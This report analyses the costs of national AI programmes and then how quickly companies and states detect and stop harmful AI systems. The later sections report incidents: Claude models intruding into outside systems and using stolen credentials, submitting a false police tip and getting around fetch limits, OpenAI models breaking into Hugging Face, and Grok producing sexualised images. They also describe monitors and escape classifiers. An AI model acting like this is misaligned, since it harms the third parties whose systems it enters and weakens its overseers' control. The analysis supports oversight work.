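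A data centre that supplies its servers with one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate (Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*). Epoch AI's database of real sites gives a higher typical figure, $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware.

To compare building with operating costs, Epoch AI spreads the price of each part over its useful life and adds the cost of capital. On this basis, the one-gigawatt centre costs $8.5 billion a year. On Epoch AI's assumptions, electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion, so a country where power costs three times as much would pay about $1.2 billion more a year. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the annual cost would rise by about $4.5 billion. For a government that buys chips, how soon it has to replace them therefore matters more than its electricity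 tariff.

Developers' computing costs are rising quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount.

### What it costs to train a model

In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg estimates that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The estimate uses Epoch AI's data, and Poleg warns that it is substantially uncertain. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

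The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Developers also pay for experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which disclosed their spending when they went public.

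| Company | Computing for research and development, one year | Share spent on final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

These figures leave out staff costs, which made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of the frontier models in Epoch AI's older study. The Z.ai figure also leaves out hardware the company owns.

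Denain and Wu estimate the price of a final run with a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for the main stage of training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The same formula gives a rough price for training the larger version of Apertus, which took about 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on Nvidia chips of the same generation as those in the formula. Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The result is 5 to 13 million chip-hours, or $8 million to $38 million, with a middle estimate of $17 million.

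South Korea's A.X K1 probably cost even less. It used 1,024 to 1,536 chips for 73 days, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $3 million to $8 million at the same prices.

Neither figure covers the full cost of a national model programme. If the final run accounted for the same share of the Swiss team's computing as it did at the three companies, the team's total computing bill would be four to ten times the cost of that run, before salaries. If a finance ministry bases its budget on the final run, the programme will soon need more money.

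### What governments have promised and spent

Government figures are harder to compare because ministers use the same words for money they have spent and money they hope others will invest. In the table, "committed" means a government has promised the money, and "announced" means the plan depends partly on investors or later decisions.

The British rows come from two UK government publications, *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) and *A decisive shift to power British AI*. India's budget comes from Singh and Sengupta. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the Indian chip count and the size of the Gulf project. The dollar figures for Apertus and Stargate UAE are estimates based on the unit costs above.

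| Programme | Amount | Status | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Compute Roadmap, July 2025 | Up to £2 billion by 2030 | Committed | A twentyfold expansion of public AI computing (over £1 billion) and a supercomputer in Edinburgh (up to £750 million) |
| UK AI Hardware Plan, June 2026 | £1.1 billion | Committed | An AI supercomputer due in 2030 (£750 million), chip development, skills |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.14 billion | Committed, with 34,381 chips in place | Computing through 14 cloud providers, and multilingual models |
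| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion | Announced in February 2025 | A few very large sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each |
| Apertus, larger version | $8–38 million | Spent | One final training run |
| Stargate UAE | $150–220 billion at full size | Announced | Up to 5 gigawatts and 2.5 million chips |

Britain's AI Hardware Plan, which the press often calls its AI sovereignty plan, is worth £1.1 billion ($1.47 billion by Reuters' conversion). Anthropic now spends that much on computing in about two weeks. At Epoch AI's prices, the £750 million for the supercomputer would buy a data centre of about 26 megawatts, a fortieth of the capacity of a large company site. The machine is meant for researchers, start-ups and public services, not for training a frontier model, and a shared research computer can be useful at that size.

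The British government plans two different £750 million machines, one for AI and one in Edinburgh mainly for scientific modelling. The AI machine will join the network that the roadmap had already promised over £1 billion to expand, so adding the roadmap's total to the newer plan's may count some of the money twice. The listed parts of the newer plan come close to £1.1 billion only if they include up to £150 million that the state-owned British Business Bank may put into an investment fund, which could earn a return, unlike a grant.

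Renting IndiaAI's 34,381 chips around the clock at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour would cost between $450 million and $900 million a year. If the government paid all of that, the IndiaAI budget would last between 15 months and two and a half years, with nothing left for models. The scheme can last longer only if users pay part of the cost or many of the chips are cheaper.

The Gulf is the only region in the table where a state-backed project approaches the size of the American companies' projects, but firm commitments there are smaller than the headline figures. HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, has procured 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips, less than one percent of the number planned for Stargate UAE.

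### The cost of duplication

Suppose building a model costs F, and serving one country with it costs m. If one supplier serves N countries at cost, each country pays F/N + m. If each country builds its own model instead, each pays F + m, and together they spend (N − 1)F more.

Anthropic's 2025 spending gives an idea of the size of F. According to Epoch AI, which relies on late-2025 press reports of the company's projections, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and $2.7 billion on running its models. If the 67 countries with government-backed AI projects in the CNAS count shared these costs equally, each would pay about $61 million for training and $40 million for running the models. But Anthropic's customers are not spread evenly across countries, so m would be much higher for a large economy than for a small one.

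| Arrangement | Fixed cost to one country | Running cost | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one frontier supplier | $61 million | $40 million | $101 million |
| Own frontier model | $4.1 billion | $40 million | $4.14 billion |
| Own model that trails the frontier | $141–216 million | $40 million | $181–256 million |
| Adapted open-weight model | Up to about $54 million | $40 million | Up to about $94 million |

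Building a frontier model alone costs about 41 times as much as sharing one. Most of the saving comes from the first few partners. Ten countries sharing the 2025 training cost of $4.1 billion would pay $410 million each. The gap in dollars has almost certainly grown since 2025. If Anthropic still devoted 60 percent of its computing to training, its training cost would be about $24 billion at its late-2026 spending rate.

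The third row, which uses the research budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai, greatly weakens the case against duplication. A country that accepts a model some way behind the frontier pays roughly twice what it would pay for its share of a frontier model, instead of 41 times.

Followers can spend less partly because someone else has already paid for the experiments. They read what the leaders publish, copy techniques that work, and sometimes train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers need fewer experiments. They found the pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and consider the evidence inconclusive. If the effect is real, followers can achieve the cost in the third row only while someone keeps spending at the level in the second.

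The fixed cost in the fourth row is Singapore's whole S$70 million programme, treated as if it paid for one model in one year. The programme covers two models, so the true figure is lower. Open weights remove nearly all of the training cost, but the country still has to pay for local data, testing and computers.

The table also assumes the same m in every row. A small model needs less computing per answer, which lowers its running cost. But a country that serves only its own citizens has idle chips at night, while a global supplier can use its chips at night to answer requests from other time zones. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without knowing how many people would use the national system.

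#### What a sole supplier can charge

Sharing a supplier is cheap only if the supplier charges close to cost. A sole supplier could in principle charge each country almost as much as the country's next best option would cost. If that option were building a frontier model, the limit would be over $4 billion. If it were adapting an open-weight model, the limit would be close to $94 million, plus whatever the better quality of the supplier's model was worth to that country. A credible alternative can therefore lower the price a government pays, even if the government never uses it.

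So far, customers have paid less than AI companies spend. Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and expected to lose $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, so its customers covered less than half of its expenses and investors paid for the rest. Investors will eventually want their money back, so a government that compares the cost of a national project with today's subscription prices may be using prices that are temporarily low.

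Most government tasks also don't need the most expensive model. Martindale (2026) reports in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models deliver 90 percent of flagship capability at one-sixth of the cost. This strengthens the case for using the cheaper options in the table, rather than a frontier subscription, for routine work such as summarising letters.

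### State capacity as insurance

A government can also pay for its own capacity in case it loses access to a foreign one. Let C be the extra yearly cost of this capacity, L the loss from one interruption, and r the share of that loss that the capacity would prevent. If p is the chance of an interruption in a given year, the expected saving is p × r × L. The capacity pays for itself when

p > C/(rL)

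Consider a government with 200,000 employees who use a foreign hosted model every working day. Assume that:

- without the model, each employee loses one hour of work a day, worth $50, so the government loses $10 million per working day
- an interruption lasts 18 days, like the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, of which 13 are working days, so L is $130 million
- the government rents 1,024 chips all year for $20 million, near the middle of Denain and Wu's price range, and spends $10 million on staff and testing, so C is $30 million
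- the fallback prevents 60 percent of the loss, because it is weaker and takes time to start.

A cluster of this size could hold about 20 copies of the largest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, if each of its 3 trillion weights took up one byte and each chip had 80 gigabytes of memory. The example assumes that 20 copies are enough for the whole workforce.

The threshold is then 30/(0.6 × 130), or 38 percent. The fallback pays for itself if such interruptions happen more often than about once every two and a half years. This condition is demanding, but the threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions.

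| Change to the example | Yearly chance above which it pays |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| The chips do other useful work in normal times, so C is $10 million | 13% |
| Nobody has rehearsed the switch, so r is 0.2 | Never |
| The interruption also stops hospitals or benefit payments, so L is $1.3 billion | 4% |
| L is $1.3 billion, but the state trains its own trailing model, so C is $246 million | 32% |
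| L is $1.3 billion, but the state trains its own frontier model, so C is $4.1 billion | Never |

"Never" means the threshold is above 100 percent, so the capacity would not pay for itself even if an interruption were certain every year. This is true of a national frontier model even if it prevents the entire loss. Such a model is defensible as insurance only if an interruption would cost the country several billion dollars a year.

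The best way to lower the threshold is to protect the services whose interruption would do the most damage. A government could reserve a much smaller cluster for hospitals and benefit payments, and leave staff who write letters without AI for three weeks. Using the chips for ordinary work the rest of the time also helps. A public research computer costs little extra as a fallback if researchers agree in advance to give it up in an emergency.

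The formula leaves out several things that could change the decision. A cautious government may pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as households do when they insure their homes. A fallback may also make a cut-off less likely, because a foreign government gains less by ordering one. But the state's own system may fail in the same emergency, for example if both systems run on the same cloud or share a security flaw. There is also very little evidence about p, since the 2026 suspension shows such interruptions happen, but one event is not enough to estimate how often.

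In the same calculation, a sovereign cloud counts as a surcharge on running costs. If it added 30 percent to the $40 million running cost in the duplication example, the country would pay an extra $12 million a year. But the surcharge pays for protection only against the risks that the contract covers. Even if a local company ran the cloud flawlessly, the foreign developer could still withdraw the model, in which case r would be close to zero.

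### The cost of safety work

After two of its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference computing it monitors. Inference means running a model, including when it attempts tasks during training. The estimate applies only to monitored inference, though some reports described it as a 20 percent increase in the cost of training. At that rate, monitoring $1 billion of inference would cost about $200 million, but the amount varies a lot between workloads. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has said it will not bill customers for the monitoring.

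Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The pauses may well have cost more. OpenAI's computing bill for 2026 comes to nearly $1 billion a week, so leaving 2 percent of its computing capacity idle for two weeks would waste almost $40 million. OpenAI may have avoided some of that cost by giving the chips other work, but the pauses still delayed its research.

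A state can afford the part of safety work that grows with use, because a national model with few users needs little monitoring, and even 20 percent of its bill is a small sum. The fixed part is harder to afford. Whether the model has ten thousand users or a hundred million, someone has to write tests in the national languages, attack the model before release and be on call when something goes wrong. A safety team that costs $5 million a year would equal almost a third of the middle estimate for the final Apertus run, but only about an hour of Anthropic's spending on computing.

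The duplication formula therefore applies to safety as well as to training, but duplicating safety work is less wasteful. Two countries that train similar models from scratch mostly pay twice for the same thing, whereas a second independent team testing the same model may find different faults and can catch the first team's mistakes.

Public testing institutes have had modest budgets. The British government started the taskforce that became AISI with £100 million in 2023, a little more than Anthropic now spends on computing in a day. Congress provided up to $10 million for AISI's American counterpart for the 2024 financial year. Chips can be a tighter limit than money, so Britain's roadmap guarantees AISI dedicated access to public computers. For a government that can afford only one of the projects in this comparison, a testing institute costs far less than a frontier model and also covers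 the foreign systems its citizens already use.

### Power, water and time

Money cannot buy computing power immediately. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) argues that chips can be delivered much faster than grids, substations, cooling systems and permits can be put in place, so capital alone does not determine where AI can be built. Cruzes works for Ciena, which makes optical network equipment, and the paper's remedy includes better optical networks, but the argument about grids does not depend on that remedy and is supported by good evidence.

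A frontier programme uses more power than most countries can spare. Thirty gigawatts of data centres would use about 25 percent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. These countries could still power a few one-gigawatt sites. Power hardly limits a fallback, because a cluster of 1,024 chips needs 1.6 to 2.4 megawatts, including cooling, on Syed and colleagues' figures.

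Water use depends mainly on the cooling method. Syed and colleagues calculate that such a cluster in the United Arab Emirates would use 34.3 million litres a year with evaporative cooling, which removes heat by letting water evaporate. Immersion cooling, in which the chips sit in a liquid that carries the heat away, would cut this to 0.57 million litres. Residents of the Emirates each use over 500 litres a day, so the larger figure equals the consumption of about 190 people.

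Scaled up at the same rate, evaporative cooling for a 5-gigawatt campus would use as much water as 400,000 to 700,000 residents, in a country that gets 42 percent of its drinking water from desalination. The better cooling method would reduce that to the equivalent of roughly 7,000 to 12,000 residents. A government should therefore settle the cooling design before it approves a large site, but it can worry much less about water for a small one.

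Location also affects emissions. Syed and colleagues estimate that the same cluster would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in Bangladesh, 13,795 in India, 1,964 in Kenya and 412 in Sweden. At an illustrative carbon price of $100 a tonne, the emissions in Bangladesh would cost $1.4 million a year, about an eighth of the cluster's annual cost at Epoch AI's rate per megawatt. Emissions alone would rarely decide whether a country should have its own fallback, but they are a good reason to run flexible work, such as overnight data processing, where power is cleaner.

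Delays affect both companies and governments. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. After builders finish the roof of a data centre, Epoch AI typically allows another 150 days to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network.

Public projects add procedures that can delay them. In July 2025 Britain planned to open the Edinburgh supercomputer in 2027, but in June 2026 it had not yet invited bids. Britain's new AI machine is due in 2030. If chips last about five years, a two-year delay means that much of the benefit comes when the design is old, unless the contract lets the government choose the chips late. Britain has partly allowed for this by holding back £250 million for specialised chips that are not yet mature.

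Spending continues after the first computers are built, because they have to be replaced. Britain's 2025 compute roadmap warned that most of the country's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. It promised regular replacement and funding over several years, but the prime minister who made that promise has since left office. Private funding is also uncertain, because a company can cancel a project, as OpenAI did in Britain.

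### Whether national spending is worth it

Supporters of national spending put security first. British MPs have warned that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting compares dependence on foreign AI with dependence on foreign energy. Magimay accepts that local hosting and open-weight models give businesses considerable control, but argues that those businesses still depend on another country if it controls the most capable models.

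That is true, but £1.1 billion does little to change it. Tristan Shortland of Infinity Group, a British technology company, objects in the same article that "sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability". The figures support him. The money is enough to give Britain research capacity and a decent fallback, but too little for it to compete at the frontier.

In September 2026 a group of UK technology executives asked the government for much more, at least £20 billion over five years in public investment, procurement guarantees and co-investment (Woollacott, 2026, in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The signatories included BT, HPE, Kainos, Sopra Steria and PA Consulting, several of which could expect to win contracts from such a programme. They may still be right about the risk, but their interest is a reason to check the size of the request. Spread evenly,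 it is about $5.3 billion a year, or seven weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing at the current rate. That is too little to compete at the frontier and far more than a fallback needs, so supporters have to justify it mainly by its benefits to industry.

The British government makes an industrial argument of this kind. It expects the world market for AI chips to reach $1 trillion a year in the early 2030s, so a 5 percent share would bring in $50 billion. The government has not estimated how much its plan raises the chance of winning that share, so the $50 billion is not a forecast. The purchasing method is more convincing. The government has made an advance market commitment for £150 million of new chips, which is a binding promise to buy products that meet a specification agreed beforehand, so taxpayers keep the money if no chip meets it.

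Data centres themselves create few jobs for what they cost. Syed and colleagues cite a $300 million American investment in African data centres that created 31.3 megawatts of capacity and about 100 direct jobs, or $3 million per job. A government that wants employment would create more jobs by spending the money on most other things.

The boom in private spending gives a country reasons both for and against building its own computing capacity. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter of 2026, and they increasingly borrow to pay for construction. If demand falls short of expectations, a country that waited could buy computing cheaply, while one that built at the peak would own expensive chips that are losing value. But a country that relied entirely on subscriptions might face sharp price rises or lose a supplier. Renting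 some capacity on short contracts limits both risks, but the hourly price is higher than on a long contract.

Syed and colleagues recommend that countries with limited resources use small language models and inexpensive fine-tuning instead of training frontier models. Singh and Sengupta use their planning model to reach a similar position, "managed interdependence", in which a country controls sensitive systems and buys the rest abroad. The cost figures support this for most countries, but a model that is too weak for a hospital's work prevents none of the hospital's losses. A government therefore has to test a cheap fallback on the actual task before it counts the savings.

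## How long it takes to detect, decide on and stop a dangerous system

A fallback helps when a country loses a system it needs. When the system itself is causing harm, someone has to stop it, and the harm continues until they do. Response time has three parts:

response time = detection + decision + execution

Detection lasts from the start of an incident until someone with the power to act knows about it. Decision lasts from then until that person or body orders a halt. Execution lasts until the harmful activity has stopped everywhere. If harm occurs at a steady rate, the total harm is that rate multiplied by the combined length of the three stages, so shortening the longest stage prevents the most harm.

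The time a company takes to disclose a danger is separate from the time it takes to stop the model. It can halt a model within a minute and tell nobody for months. It can also announce a danger that it has no means of stopping, which still lets the people affected change their passwords or discard false information.

The usual argument that a single company responds faster than a state covers only hosted models and has three premises. The first is that one party decides, so nobody has to wait for ministries to agree. The second is that every copy of the model runs on servers the company can reach. The third is that the company holds the logs, so it sees trouble first. If true, these premises shorten the time it takes to decide, stop the system and detect the danger, respectively.

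### Stopping a model on the company's own servers

The premise about reaching every copy has the best evidence. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services have separate means of taking a model offline, but it gives no time for them.

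OpenAI also limits how long the decision can take. Under a rule from August 2026, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, the flagged process stops (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). This is a good rule because when staff are in doubt, the process stops without anyone having to argue for it. A mistaken halt does fairly little harm in research, where it wastes computing time, but it could do more if hospitals rely on the model.

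Both limits start only once there is an alert. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had reportedly worked on their own over a weekend, and a fast switch doesn't help until someone knows there is a reason to use it.

### Logs that nobody had read

Anthropic's incidents in 2026 are the best test of whether the organisation that holds the logs detects problems first. On July 30 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January. The first search had missed it, and the company found it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

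All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet. Anthropic had a record of the January intrusion for six to eight months before anyone there knew what it contained. It found the missing transcripts partly because it was preparing material for METR, an outside assessor.

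Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Few governments could search on this scale, so the premise is partly true. A company can search very thoroughly once it decides to look, but here the delay came before that decision.

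Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations in the first three cases had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them. In one case, a software package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then obtained and used. Anthropic could have contained only part of this incident by halting Claude, which would have prevented further action but left the package on the 15 machines.

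#### The false tip in Philadelphia

A less dangerous incident has more exact dates. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

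Anthropic discovered on September 28 that one of its AI models had submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website, 72 days after the submission, according to Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. It told the police nine days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, though Landymore gives October 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

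The site had marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. But the police had the tip in their records the whole time and did not know a machine had written it. They would probably never have found out without Anthropic's notice.

On October 9, Anthropic published more details in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on what Claude could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier intrusions.

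That judgement seems right about severity. But minor incidents may be better evidence about response time than serious ones, because nobody was looking for them. They show how long an unwanted action can go unnoticed in the logs when it triggers no alarm.

Anthropic has since tried to automate detection. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so detection, decision and execution happen almost together. This is probably the best available answer to an escape. It would help less in a case like Philadelphia, where Claude's task was to work on live web pages. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company chose a blunter remedy for such cases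 and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

State testers can have the same trouble. In August 2026 Britain's AISI reported that an AI agent had behaved in unsanctioned ways during the institute's own cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5. Any organisation that runs capable models, public or private, faces the problem of monitoring them.

### The Grok images

Having one party decide saves time only if that party wants to act. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the AI model built into it, to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly. xAI trained and ran Grok and also owned X at the time, so the whole stack, including the platform where the harm appeared, belonged to one company.

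The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, between December 29 and January 8. The timeline counts days from December 29.

| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | Reuters reports a flood of sexualised images. French ministers refer the matter to prosecutors, and India gives X 72 hours to act | 4 |
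| January 5 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, says it has made urgent contact with X | 7 |
| January 8 | The European Commission orders X to preserve its documents about Grok | 10 |
| January 9 | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers | 11 |
| January 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok | 12 |
| January 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok | 13 |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 14 |
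| January 14 | X announces that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. California's attorney general opens an investigation | 16 |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens formal proceedings | 28 |
| February 3 | French investigators search X's Paris offices, and Britain's data protection regulator opens an investigation | 36 |

Detection took almost no time, because the images were public and victims were complaining about them. xAI could also restrict Grok quickly, because it could change what Grok did for every user from its own servers. The decision therefore took nearly all of the 11 days before the first restriction. That restriction left the tools open to paying users, and Grok still produced such images in some cases when Reuters reporters tested it after the second restriction.

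At the estimated rate of about 190 images a minute, a company that followed OpenAI's research limits (30 minutes to decide and 35 seconds to stop) would have let through about 5,800 more images after the first alert. The comparison is a little unfair, because a rule for research jobs is much easier to follow than one for a popular product. But it suggests that the harm came mostly from the time taken to decide, rather than the time needed to stop the system.

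The first government to block Grok did so a day after the company's own first restriction. The blocks also protected people less than they seemed to, because users in other countries could still alter a photograph of an Indonesian woman after Indonesia blocked Grok. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after the company gave assurances.

The formal investigations came later still, but their dates are a poor measure of how fast a state can stop something, because a regulator investigates to establish whether a company broke the law and whether to punish it. It is better to compare the dates of the two blocks with those of the company's restrictions. Even those dates may understate the states' effect, because the broader restriction followed two blocks, a British investigation and several public threats. This order of events doesn't prove that the pressure caused the change,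 but xAI had known about the images for at least 12 days by then and had gained no new technical ability in that time.

### Italy and DeepSeek

A regulator with emergency powers can move much faster. On January 28, 2025, eight days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data its service collected and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante considered this reply wholly inadequate and on January 30 ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

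The Garante went from a first question to a binding order in two days, which is quick for any government. It could do this because it had the power to decide alone, under a law that let it act before finishing its investigation. The speed that people attribute to companies comes from having one decision-maker with clear powers, and a state can arrange that too.

DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores the day before the order, but anyone in Italy could still download and run R1 because it was an open-weight model. This hardly mattered for the Garante's purposes, since a copy running on a computer in Italy sends no data to China. If the danger had been in the model itself, the order would have left most of that danger in place.

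The Garante had used similar powers against ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day and restored access four weeks later, after making changes. The order stopped the service this quickly because OpenAI wanted to stay in the Italian market and ChatGPT had no published weights.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Companies' own procedures often set no deadlines. The incident response section of OpenAI's legal framework lists detection, triage, investigation, mitigation and external reporting, but sets no time limit for any internal stage. For external reporting, OpenAI promises to meet legal deadlines. The section also includes regulators and the press among the ways an incident may come to light.

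Those deadlines differ considerably.

| Rules | First report due | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | When the provider learns that its model was involved |
| California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
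| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

The European code sets reporting deadlines by the kind of harm. Developers must report a power cut sooner than a death, because a report about a failing grid may still help to contain the damage. California requires faster reports of imminent harm for the same reason. New York has the shortest general deadline, but it runs only from when the developer "determines" that an incident has occurred, which leaves the developer some room to keep investigating first.

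None of the three reporting deadlines starts when the incident occurs. A developer that took seven months to find an intrusion and reported it the next day would be on time under all three sets of rules. The deadlines therefore shorten the time between finding an incident and disclosing it, and they may give a company a slight reason not to search its logs too hard, since it need not report what it has not found.

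Many incidents also fall outside the definitions. SB 53 covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It does not cover a false tip on a police website that ended up in the spam folder. Even if it did, Anthropic's nine-day wait before telling the police would have met California's 15-day deadline.

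The reports go to authorities, so the public may wait longer for the information. California's Office of Emergency Services receives them and will publish summaries once a year, without naming the developers. The summaries will be useful for spotting trends, but they won't help someone whose systems a model has just entered.

Most national models are too small for these duties to apply. The larger Apertus model falls below the computing threshold shared by New York and California, and even below the European Union's, which is a tenth as high. A state that builds such a model will have an incident-reporting deadline only if it sets one for itself.

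### How a state would stop its own model

The operator of state-controlled servers would take the same technical steps as a company, revoking users' access, ending the running jobs and, if necessary, disconnecting the machines. This should take minutes if everything is in one national computing centre. OpenAI's 35 seconds is a reasonable guide to what is possible, but OpenAI built a system for the purpose, and a public computing centre would have to build and test its own.

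Most national programmes are more scattered than that. India's runs on 14 cloud providers, so a halt order would have to reach all of them and would take as long as the slowest one took to comply. In Switzerland, organisations outside the Apertus project run their own copies of the model, such as the canton of Ticino, which uses one for its translation system. Someone has to keep a list of such deployments, with a telephone number for each that is answered at all hours.

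Deciding to stop a system may take longer than shutting it down. A company's chief executive can halt a product and explain later, but a minister who halts a benefits service may need legal authority and will hear the same day from people who miss a payment. A state can shorten the decision by letting one official suspend a system for a few days while others review the suspension, much as the Garante did with DeepSeek. Without such a rule, it is unclear which of a national model's several owners should switch it off.

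A state's power to enforce orders within its borders helps most with models it did not build. If a dangerous open-weight model spread through a country's businesses, the government could order all of them to stop running it, but the company that released the model could not.

#### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a model's weights are public, the work of stopping it has no end. The developer usually doesn't know who has downloaded them. Users also compress the model, retrain it and merge it with others, so a search for the original file would miss many modified versions. A copy can run on an offline machine for years without anyone outside knowing.

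Meta lost control of its first Llama model within a week of offering it to approved researchers on February 24, 2023. Someone posted the weights for anyone to download, and the model kept circulating even after Meta asked websites to take down copies.

Once a model's weights are public, the available measures can reduce new harm but don't stop existing harm. The developer can remove the weights from its own page and warn users. Hosting sites can take down copies, cloud companies can refuse to run them, and governments can order both to do so. These steps work well against careless users and ordinary businesses, who prefer to obey the law, but badly against someone who wanted the model for its dangerous ability. The better defence against that person is to fix what the model could attack, for example by patching a software flaw, and the response time then depends on how quickly the defenders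 act.

The Apertus documentation advises users to download an updated output filter every six months. The filter removes personal data that people have asked the project to delete. This is a thoughtful way to protect privacy, but it would be far too slow in an emergency, and it has no effect when a user doesn't download the filter.

### Emergency plans and exercises

Some governments have begun to include AI in their general emergency planning. China's revised national emergency response plan, published in February 2025, lists AI security as a risk alongside cyberattacks and epidemics. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to add AI to its playbooks for responding to cyber incidents. Both plans are starting points, since governments must still decide who can order a halt and which operators must obey.

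In June 2024, CISA also brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for a four-hour tabletop exercise, in which they talked through an invented cybersecurity incident involving AI without touching real systems. CISA held a second exercise later that year and in January 2025 published a playbook on how companies and government should share information about such incidents.

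These exercises mainly shorten the time it takes to decide, because people learn whom to call and what they are allowed to do. They do little to speed up detection, since the organisers announce the incident at the start. To learn its response time, a government would have to plant a harmless fault in a running system without telling the operators, and measure how long each stage took. Banks and armed forces test themselves in roughly this way. For a national model, such a test would be cheap and more informative than a written plan.

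### Which stage takes longest

The measured times vary by several orders of magnitude across cases. A dash means the stage did not arise or there is no usable figure.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research models under its 2026 limits | – | Up to 30 minutes after an alert | Up to 35 seconds | – |
| Claude's intrusion of January 2026 | 6 to 8 months | – | – | Public in September |
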